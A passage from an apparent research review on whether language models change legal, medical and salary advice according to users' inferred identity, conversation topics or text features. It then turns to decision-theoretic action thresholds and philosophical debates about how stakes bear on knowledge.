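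The regression for the bias coefficient has a related weakness. It includes each conversation 100 times, once for every legal question, but the researchers left out the term for the individual user because its estimated variance was close to zero. If some conversations shift many answers in the same direction, the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

#### Consistency without correctness

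The researchers checked whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct. When Llama 3 gives women more favourable answers than men, it may be understating men's rights or overstating women's. The published results don't show which. A doctor reviewed the medical questions, but the paper doesn't mention a lawyer reviewing the legal ones.

The researchers used the US government's website to write two questions about each of 50 benefits, one where the user qualified and one where the user did not. They could have reported separately how often the models wrongly told each group that it was ineligible, which would have shown whom the errors harmed.

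Yes-or-no answers, like the single-letter answers in the test of ChatGPT Health, don't show differences in explanation, such as whether the model tells a tenant that the rule depends on the lease. The earlier conversations also differed in subject as well as style, so a gap between groups may come from the subjects rather than the users' identity. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines this possibility.

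### Names of people in the case

Some experiments simulate requests for advice and vary the name of someone the user is asking about. In *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), that person might be the owner of a car the user wants to buy. The study combined 42 prompts with 40 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 responses. GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers to sellers with typically Black or female names. Names associated with Black women led to the worst results overall.

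The researchers work at a law school, but none of their prompts contains a legal question. The bias would not necessarily hurt users either, since a buyer may benefit from a lower offer. The most relevant result for law is that GPT-4 suggested virtually the same offers for every group when the prompt included the car's book value of $15,000. Quoting the relevant statute in a legal question might similarly reduce the effect of a name, but Salinas and colleagues did not test this.

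Harašta and colleagues asked four models how a Czech court should divide the care of the children in a divorce case of the kind a parent might describe to a chatbot. One parent had a problem such as heavy drinking, debt or violence towards the other parent. In one version the parents were called Adam and Eve, and in the other Parent 1 and Parent 2.

Eve had taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so gender was not the only difference between them. The version without names helps separate the effect of gender from the effects of leave and income, since Parent 2 had the same history as Eve. The table shows the average share of care that each parent received when that parent had the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent 2 and Parent 1.

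| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Difference linked to the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.31% | 48.86% | 31.67% | 34.51% | 14.71 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.37% | 35.35% | 32.82% | 31.76% | 5.04 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.45% | 32.99% | 27.27% | 30.16% | 4.65 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.74% | 40.72% | 38.51% | 41.55% | −0.06 points |

Some of the figures behind Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent strong favouritism towards mothers are suspicious. When Eve had been violent towards Adam, she received 67.89% of the care on average, while Parent 2 received 30% in the same situation. If the script had recorded the other parent's share by mistake, Eve's true share would be 32.11%, close to Parent 2's. The same mistake could explain the figures for a parent who controlled the children's social contacts, where Eve's 60% would become 40%, close to Parent 2's 38.42%.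 It is hard to rule out because Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full replies.

The paper describes its results as preliminary and reports no significance tests. About 13% of the 2,880 runs gave no usable answer. The experiment changed the names of the parents in the dispute but nothing about the person asking.

By contrast, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) varies the user's stated identity by adding phrases such as "As a woman" to requests for help with unlawful acts in Chinese and US settings. It measures whether the model helps, not whether the model states the law correctly.

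### Decisions about defendants and litigants

A legal adviser may look for arguments that help the client, while a judge has to treat both sides alike. An experiment in which a model acts as a judge therefore doesn't show how the same model would advise one of the parties.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets by a criminal defendant. According to Kearney and colleagues, models were more likely to impose a harsher sentence if the tweets were in African American Vernacular English than if they were in standard American English. Kearney and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant difference between the two dialects in the advice models gave users on where to live and which university to attend. Neither experiment tested whether a user's dialect changes the legal advice they receive.

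Researchers disagree on which facts about a defendant should affect a legal judgment. *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain* (2024) changes a defendant's gender, adult age or career and treats any resulting change in the conviction or prison term as a fault, but it lists remorse among the facts that can properly affect a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which remorse was among the details treated as irrelevant. Both positions can be right, because remorse may justify a shorter sentence but usually has no bearing on guilt.

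*Judge AI* tests GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. One version of the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other mocked the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. In 100 runs, GPT-4o generally followed the earlier ruling, and how sympathetic the defendant was had no significant effect on its decisions.

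The results for other models were mixed. Sympathy had no significant effect in any run with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which, like GPT-4o, received summaries of the longest documents. Four other models received the full documents and were each tested at two temperature settings. Sympathy helped the defendant in three of these eight tests, hurt him in one and had no significant effect in four, including both tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

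The summaries probably did not remove the details that made the defendant sympathetic, though Posner and Saran suggest they may have. According to their description of the method, those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o received word for word. The summaries covered only the trial judgment and the earlier ruling.

The role assigned in the prompt also mattered. When GPT-4o acted as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right, it agreed with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant significantly more often, whereas the human judges had leaned the other way. Users seeking legal advice do not usually tell a chatbot to act as a judge, so tests that assign this role may miss effects that would appear in ordinary use.

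*Silicon Formalism*, by Posner and Saran, tested GPT-5 on a dispute over a car crash. The court papers made either the injured passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for example by describing one as a paramedic and the other as a drug dealer. The model had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law or Kansas law, which used to limit compensation. GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges gave it in 52% of their decisions.

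The less accurate models are more informative, because a model with a perfect score makes no errors that sympathy could explain. o4-mini departed from the expected law in 21% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 25%, but which party was sympathetic had no significant effect on either model. Llama 4 Maverick did tend to avoid the limit on compensation, as the human judges had. GPT-4.1 was wrong half the time because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, even when the rule required the law of the place where the crash happened.

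## Whether models respond to identity or to other features of the text

When a model gives women and men different answers to the same legal question, it may be basing its answers on their inferred gender. It may also be responding to other features of their writing, if the women and men in the study discussed different subjects or used different words. Kearney and colleagues' experiment can't separate these possibilities, but two studies from 2026 tried to.

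### Two explanations

According to the identity explanation, the model infers the user's likely identity from the text, and this inference changes its answer. The inference can be wrong, so a man misidentified as a woman would get the answers the model gives to women.

According to the text explanation, a model's answers can change without it guessing the user's identity. Every word in a conversation can affect the probability of the words that follow, so a chat about budget travel might lower a salary recommendation regardless of who wrote it. Recommendations would then differ between groups only if one group has such chats more often than another.

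| Comparison | Identity explanation predicts | Text explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Different cues for the same group | Similar shifts | Shifts that depend on the words each cue adds |
| The same kind of cue for two groups | Different shifts | Similar shifts if the wording is similar |
| A cue from which the model can't recognise the group | No shift | Possibly a large shift |
| Two members of one group who discuss different topics | Similar answers | Different answers |

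The same model can respond both to the user's identity and to other features of the text. A chat about wedding dresses might change a later answer directly, or by leading the model to treat the user as a woman.

### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million prompts. To create the prompts, they expanded 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about symptoms, salaries and legal rights into 14,440 variants, then added cues suggesting that the user was Black or white, or male or female.

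The first two cues were short notes placed before the question, one giving a first name such as Tyrone and the other an explicit label such as "a Black male". The third was dialect, for which GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English and a native speaker checked the translations. The fourth was an earlier conversation between a real American user and a chatbot.

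For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation averaged about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group, and was about 0.98 between Black and white users under the same kind of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers much more than the race it suggested did.

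Random variation probably exaggerates this contrast. The researchers measured every shift from the same no-cue answers, so chance variation in those answers raises all the correlations. But the dialect results are noisier than those for Black names, because each question had only one dialect translation, while the name results average over 100 names per list. This noise would lower dialect's correlation with the other cues (about 0.49) even if the underlying effects were similar.

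The contrast is also much weaker for explicit labels. With labels, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.89, not far above the 0.84 correlation between labels and names for the same group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* likewise reports that highly explicit cues have stronger effects than implicit ones. The identity explanation predicts this, since a model doesn't have to guess an identity that a label states.

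#### Reversals of direction

The choice of cue often determined which group appeared to be favoured. For race, at least two cues gave opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, and the count was the same for gender. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to legal questions about 4% less often for Black users than for white users under one cue and about 2% more often under another. A single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

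Many of these reversals involve very small effects. Llama's salary recommendations for Black users ranged from 0.6% below those for white users to 1.5% above, depending on the cue. With up to a million prompts per cue and task, even gaps this small can be statistically significant.

The kind of cue had a much larger effect. In a smaller test with repeated runs, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to 72% of health questions under one condition and to 92% under another. The standard deviation across runs was at most 1.3 percentage points, so random variation between runs can't explain the 20-point difference.

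### Guessed race and readability

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the cues by asking them to guess each user's race as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
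| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The researchers then used regressions to predict the models' answers from the race the model guessed, the race the cue was meant to suggest, and the text's Flesch–Kincaid grade. This grade uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of US schooling needed to read a text. The regressions compared different versions of the same question.

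Readability significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, and the race the model guessed did so in seven. Where guessed race was significant, it had a larger coefficient than the race the cue was meant to suggest. On health questions, Llama was 5.0 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when it guessed that the user was Black, but only 0.4 points more likely when the cue was meant to suggest this. Each additional grade of reading difficulty lowered the chance of a "yes" by 1.2 points. Earlier conversations raised the reading difficulty by about five grades, which corresponds to a fall of about six points in the chance of a "yes".

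These results give some support to both explanations but don't establish a cause. The guess and the advice came from separate prompts, and the same words could have influenced both. Readability may also be a proxy for other features of a cue. For example, including an earlier conversation made a prompt four to seven times as long and much more positive in tone.

Controlling for features of the text weakened some of the evidence that models respond to identity. On legal questions, the coefficient for Llama's guess about the user's identity fell from 9.4 points to 4.2 with a control for readability, and to 0.4 with further controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness. On health questions, it was still 4.1 points with all these controls. GPT-5.2's guesses had no significant effect on its health or legal answers, but it recommended salaries about $1,240 higher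 when it guessed that the user was Black.

#### A model that never guessed race from dialect

OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, but it answered "yes" to health questions about 8% more often and recommended salaries about 8% lower when prompts were in African American Vernacular English. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the linguistic form of a cue can change a model's behaviour without any measurable prediction of the user's race.

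But OLMo 2 was bad at the guessing task in general. It failed to answer "Black" for about a third of the prompts that stated the user was Black. Its failure to name a race from dialect is therefore weak evidence that the model did not internally associate dialect with race.

The other two models sometimes recognised race from dialect. Among the dialect prompts alone, Llama recommended salaries $11,057 lower when it guessed "Black" than when it did not, while GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $6,214 higher. This analysis did not control for which question was asked, so the gaps may arise partly because the models guessed "Black" more often for some jobs than for others.

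### The topic of an earlier conversation

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues looked more closely at earlier conversations. They placed 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five domains after conversations from two datasets. These were PRISM, which Kearney and colleagues had also used, and the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations by people in India and the United States. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

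Some differences between groups were statistically significant but small. The average significant gap between the two most distinct groups ranged from 0.75 percentage points in law to 2.52 in government benefits. The largest gap was 4.92 points, or about two and a half of the 50 questions. For salaries, the average gap was $360 and the largest was $571. By contrast, answers after two individual conversations could differ by up to 50 points, or by up to $20,000 for salaries.

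Unsurprisingly, the most extreme pair of conversations differs more than two group averages do. A fairer test compares pairs of users who share a group, a topic, both or neither. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two PRISM users in a pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

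Discussing different topics added $173 to $184 to the difference between two users' recommendations, more than ten times the $3 to $14 added by belonging to different groups. But two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic got recommendations almost $1,500 apart, so neither factor explains most of the variation.

One reason may be that PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics. The Community Alignment Dataset allows a finer comparison, because most of its conversations began with one of 560 set prompts. In that dataset, a regression that included topic, demographic traits, emotion, politeness and other features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors.

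Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about budgets or job searches led to lower ones, which makes intuitive sense. It is harder to explain why models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor if they had discussed pets, and less likely if they had asked for creative writing.

On legal questions, the effect of a conversation's topic depended on the model. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma gave users more favourable answers and Qwen gave less favourable ones. Such opposite reactions could help explain why the two models in Kearney and colleagues' study tended to favour different groups in their legal answers.

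#### How far topics explain group differences

A topic can act as a proxy for a group if that group discusses it more often than others do. Younger PRISM participants talked about job searches more than older ones did, and models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Women and non-binary participants more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, a topic that led to more liberal answers on political questions.

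Topic predicts differences between individual conversations well, but the broad topic categories in the regression explain little of the small differences between groups. Adding them reduced the influence of demographic traits by only 14% on average. In PRISM, where participants had at least some choice of topic, the reduction averaged about 7% in the published figures. It was about 20% in the Community Alignment Dataset, but the researchers say that its set prompts were randomly assigned, so those topics can't reflect what different groups prefer to discuss.

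### Whether models can identify users

The identity explanation can hold only if the model has some information about who the user is. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues first tested this by asking Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven traits of the user from each PRISM conversation. They compared its score with the score from always guessing the most common group.

Kimi scored higher than this rule on only two traits, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and whether the user was a native English speaker (70.4% against 58.9%). On ethnicity it scored 68.4%, below the rule's 73.2%. It never predicted that a user was 55 or older.

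The researchers also trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama. These are simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't state when asked. Most did better than guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. When the choice was between two equally common groups, the best scores were around 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

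These results show that one conversation usually reveals little about a user's identity, but even an unreliable guess can affect the advice. Suppose a model classifies users' gender correctly 55% of the time and recommends a clinic visit 10 percentage points less often to those it classifies as women. It will classify 55% of women and 45% of men as women, so the average gap between the two groups will be only one point. A small difference between groups can therefore result from a much larger effect of inferred identity.

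Gourabathina and colleagues' 2025 results on inferred gender fit the possibility that models respond to identity, but the wording that led a model to guess "woman" could also have changed its advice directly.

### Internal representations of the user

If a model infers a user's identity, researchers should be able to find a representation of the user in its activations and change its answer by altering that representation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported doing both with Llama 2 Chat 13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write thousands of conversations, playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Linear probes on the model's activations then identified these traits with 94% to 98% accuracy.

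The researchers also shifted the model's activations towards a chosen trait. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, with no access to a language model, and it identified the traits about as accurately as the probes did (92% to 98%). The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents its user, though Garg adds that it doesn't rule this out either.

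Chen and colleagues also tested the probes in conversations with 19 real users. After six turns, the average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%. But all 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have averaged at least 82%.

The flight example is stronger evidence because it shows that a change along one internal direction can alter a factual answer. It does not show how often ordinary messages cause a change that large.

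#### Stereotyped topics

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández later avoided the problem Garg identified. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), they trained probes only on introductions where users either stated a trait or gave no information about it. They then applied the probes to conversations where users never stated the trait but mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

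After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Tests that only ask a model to guess the user's identity, like the one by Tonneau and colleagues, may therefore miss the model's internal associations.

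This finding may not apply to ordinary advice. The conversations contained six stereotyped topics in a row, far more than most real ones would. The researchers also read the activations after adding the words "I think the race of this user is", so the model may have formed the association only because those words prompted it to guess.

#### From activations to answers

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether such activations are associated with changes in a model's output. They asked five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to recommend films after matched pairs of conversations, one neutral and one containing cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African-American holiday. The more the cues changed the activations, the more they tended to change the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

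The researchers then altered the activations directly. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the direction associated with race lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. At that strength, the intervention reversed the race-related component and made it four times as large, rather than just removing it.

This is good evidence that the activations affect the recommendations, but Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models inferred anyone's identity. A model might recommend films about Black history after a mention of Kwanzaa only because the subjects are related. Film recommendations are also more likely to follow a conversation's topic than medical or legal answers should be.

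*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) also looked for internal associations with race in clinical tasks. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. In some cases, these features revealed associations between race and other content that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

### What the text explanation excuses

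The evidence suggests that models respond to identity with some cues and to other features of the text with others. When a user's race is stated explicitly, Llama and GPT-5.2 recognise it almost every time, and it changes the pattern of their answers more than a name does. When the only cue is an earlier conversation, models can seldom identify the user's group, and the conversation's topic predicts their answers better than the group does. Names and dialect fall between these cases, and existing tests don't show how much of their effect depends on a guess about identity.

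If models respond to other features of the text rather than to identity, a gap between two groups does not by itself show that a model treats people differently because of their race or gender. In that case, a result from one cue, such as a list of names, also may not hold for people who reveal their background in another way.

A person either qualifies for a government benefit or does not. If a model answers the same eligibility question differently after two conversations, at least one answer is wrong, whether the model responded to the user's identity or to other features of the text. A gap of 50 percentage points between two conversations means at least 25 of the 50 answers differ.

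A small difference between groups also doesn't mean that individuals get consistent advice. Suppose that half the women and half the men in a study have recently chatted about pets, and that this raises the chance of a model telling them to see a doctor from 40% to 60%. Both groups would average 50%, so comparing women with men would show no difference. But two women with the same symptoms could differ by 20 percentage points in their chances of being told to see a doctor, because only one of them had chatted about pets.

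Even if models respond to features of the text rather than to identity, some differences between groups remain. For example, OLMo 2 tends to recommend a lower salary to a person who writes in African American Vernacular English than to someone who asks the same question in standard American English, even if it never identifies either user's race.

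## When higher stakes justify a different answer

Two people with the same calf pain, and the same chance that a blood clot is causing it, can reasonably get different advice if one lives next to a hospital and the other lives alone near a village clinic, four hours from the nearest hospital. A clot in the leg can break off and block an artery in the lungs, and the second person would wait much longer for emergency treatment. That delay is a good reason to advise the second person to have the leg checked today, but a typing error in their message would not be.

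### The action threshold

A simple rule from decision theory explains the difference. Let p be the probability that a patient has a serious condition, H the harm of missing it, and C the cost of a visit that turns out to be unnecessary. Staying at home has an expected harm of p × H, and going to the clinic has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The visit is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

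which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If missing the condition is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit (H = 99, C = 1), the threshold is 1%. If it is nine times as bad (H = 9, C = 1), the threshold is 10%. A patient with a 5% chance of the condition should go to the clinic in the first case and stay home in the second.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to C, so it stays the same if both double. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason for caution. The threshold falls when a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm.

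The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule in 1975 for decisions about treatment. They wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm) (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018). The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts one who does not. With H as the benefit and C as the harm, this equals C / (C + H).

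In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should test only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the test's risks and errors outweigh what it could reveal. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

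The size of each harm depends partly on what the patient cares about. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in the formula:

treatment threshold = v × h / (r × m)

Here h is the risk of serious harm from the treatment, m is the risk of a bad outcome if the disease goes untreated, and r is the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. The weight v is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm compared with the disease's. Suppose 25% of people with an untreated clot have a bad outcome, and a blood thinner prevents 80% of those outcomes but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. For a patient who considers both harms equally bad, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.25), or 10%. For one who considers bleeding twice as bad, it is 20%. If both have a 15% chance of a clot and no further test is available, only the first should take the drug.

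The rule describes what a consistent decision-maker should do, but doctors often do something else. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from those used in practice. They suggest this may be partly because earlier versions of the rule left out patients' values.

### Three reasons for different advice

A detail about the user can justify different advice if it changes the probability of the condition, the harm from missing it, or the downsides of acting. The table shows this for the patient with calf pain, using invented numbers.

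| Detail in the message | Chance of a clot | H | C | Threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9 | 1 | 10% | Stay at home |
| Knee surgery two weeks ago | 15% | 9 | 1 | 10% | Visit |
| Lives alone, four hours from a hospital | 6% | 19 | 1 | 5% | Visit |
| Already has a clinic appointment that afternoon | 6% | 9 | 0.5 | 5.3% | Visit |
| Several typing errors | 6% | 9 | 1 | 10% | Stay at home |

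Surgery makes a blood clot more likely, distance from a hospital makes a missed clot more dangerous, and an existing appointment makes it easier to get checked. A typing error, a name or a row of exclamation marks normally does none of these things. In rare cases, spelling does matter because it changes the probability of a condition, as when a sudden inability to write suggests a stroke.

Some details affect more than one of these quantities. If the village had no clinic, the patient who lives far from a hospital would also have a long journey to see any doctor. If that doubled C to 2, the threshold would rise from 5% to 9.5%, and a patient with a 6% chance of a clot would be better off staying at home. A model that always recommended a visit to users who said "I live alone in the country" would fail to account for the longer journey.

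The harm from acting can also be medical. Blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, so a clot must be more likely to justify giving them to a patient who recently had a bleeding ulcer. In this case, a detail that makes the patient more vulnerable is a reason for less treatment.

The same reasoning applies to legal advice. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord's notice to leave is valid. The answer depends on the law and on what the notice says, so it should be the same whether the court hearing is tomorrow or in six weeks. But what the tenant should do next does depend on the date, because delay is riskier when the hearing is close. With six weeks left, the tenant can collect documents and book an appointment with a free legal service. With a hearing tomorrow, the most important advice is to turn up, because a court may rule against a tenant who doesn't, and to ask there about a duty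 lawyer or a postponement. If a model said the notice was valid with one hearing date and invalid with the other, it would have got the law wrong in one of those answers.

### Small changes near the threshold

When a patient's risk is close to the threshold for recommending a visit, a tiny change in the estimate can reverse the advice. If the threshold is 10%, a model should recommend staying at home when it estimates the risk at 9.9% and a visit when it estimates the risk at 10.1%. A study that records only yes-or-no answers would count this small difference as a complete change of advice.

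The share of recommendations that change therefore depends on which cases the researchers choose. Suppose typing errors lower a model's estimate by half a percentage point for every patient. If the original estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, the errors change the recommendation for 2.5% of patients. If they are spread evenly from 9% to 11%, the same errors change it for 25%.

Far from the threshold, as in the test with short biographies, even a large movement in the estimate may leave the answer unchanged.

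A reversal close to the threshold also matters less to the patient, provided the estimate is roughly right. The expected harm of staying at home minus that of going is

(C + H) × (p − threshold)

With H = 9 and C = 1, a patient with a 9.9% risk who goes to the clinic is worse off by only 0.01, or a hundredth of an unnecessary visit, while a patient with a 50% risk who stays at home is worse off by 4. But if the model's estimate is near 10% and the true risk is 50%, a small change in the estimate can do serious harm, and no one can tell this from the model's own numbers.

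### The probability and the advice

Living far from a hospital changes what a patient should do about a 6% chance of a blood clot, but it doesn't change the probability. If a model gave the distant patient a higher probability than a patient near the hospital, it would be treating the consequences of a clot as evidence for one. Researchers can check for this mistake by asking the model for the probability and the recommendation separately.

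*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with exam questions. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost a stated penalty for a wrong one, and scored zero if it declined to answer. The penalty, λ, ranged from 0.1 to 100. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10.

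The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which was correct because a penalty is not evidence about the answer. But they also kept answering almost every question. On a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the best decision given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Applying the threshold to its stated confidence from outside would have raised its average score, adjusted for penalty size, from −0.54 to −0.09. Declining every question would have scored zero, so the model was also too confident for the rule to work well.

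The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model declines to answer far more than the stakes do. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) prompted 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to answer short factual questions only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

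Moon then gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it sharply. Larger models can do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B declined more questions as the instructed threshold rose.

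None of these tests asked for medical or legal advice, but they are a reason not to assume that a model has weighed the stakes just because mentioning them changed its advice. If a patient "lives alone, four hours from a hospital" and the model recommends a visit, it may be responding to the word "alone". A better test would change only the travel time, from ten minutes to four hours, and check whether the recommendation changes while the stated probability stays the same.

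### Do stakes change what a person knows?

Chatbots often state conclusions, such as "this is not a clot", instead of probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes make such conclusions harder to justify or only change what a person should do.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin should take more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended it to earlier steps in research, such as deding whether a borderline patch on a slide of rat liver counts as a tumour. A chatbot's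 advice can depend on a similar early step, such as whether to treat "a bit tight" as chest pain.

One reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus does not specify who will receive the vaccine. The same confidence in that hypothesis might justify vaccinating monkeys but not children, so no single standard for accepting it would suit both uses.

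Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 6% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 6%, which also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. This objection has some force against chatbots, because the percentages they give are themselves uncertain. But a user can apply their own threshold even to a rough estimate, which they can't do if the chatbot only says "this is not a clot".

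#### The case that knowledge depends on stakes

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, make the stronger claim that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for them. In their example, a stranger at a Boston station says that the train stops in Foxboro. A passenger who hardly cares can know this from the stranger's remark. They argue that a passenger whose career depends on getting to Foxboro does not know it after hearing the same remark, and should check.

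They accept that intuitions about such cases are not decisive. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, offer an argument with three premises:

1. Knowledge does not require certainty.
2. If enough is at stake, a small remaining doubt can make it wrong to act without checking.
3. A person who knows that an option will have the best outcome is justified in choosing it.

If the second passenger knew that the train stops in Foxboro, they would also know that boarding at once will have the best outcome, and by the third premise they would be justified in boarding without checking. But with so much at stake, they are not justified. They therefore do not know that the train stops there, although the first passenger knows it from the same evidence.

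#### The case that stakes affect only action

Evidentialists take the opposing view, that justified belief depends only on evidence. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) illustrates this view with a host who has made two similar-looking sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one without, and remembers which is which. The host then learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. Evidentialists think the host still knows which sandwich is safe, because the evidence is the same, but should now act differently.

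The threshold rule fits this view easily, since it uses a probability and two losses but not knowledge. *Knowledge and Action* (2008), by John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, describes the view as a standard picture of rational action, although both philosophers think knowledge matters.

Baron Reed's *Practical Matters Do Not Affect Whether You Know* gives a counterexample to the third premise. Reed imagines a quiz in which he wins a jelly bean for giving the year of Julius Caesar's birth and gets a horrible electric shock for a wrong answer. He remembers that it was 100 BC but sensibly keeps quiet. It seems natural to say that he knows the date and that a jelly bean isn't worth the risk.

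He then adds a second game, played at the same time, which pays $1,000 for the same answer and punishes a mistake with a slap on the wrist. The player should answer in the second game and stay silent in the first. If knowing the date were both necessary and sufficient for relying on it, as some defenders of the stakes view hold, the player would both know it and not know it at once.

Fantl and McGrath's best reply is that a shipowner would sound absurd reasoning that "the ship is seaworthy, which is a reason to send it out, but there is a serious risk that it isn't, which is a reason not to". Someone who takes the risk seriously no longer treats the ship's seaworthiness as a settled fact. Reed agrees that people stop relying on a belief when they start to worry about error, but concludes only that knowledge is not always safe to act on. They therefore disagree about whether it can make sense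 to say "I know this is the best option, but I'm not going to take the chance".

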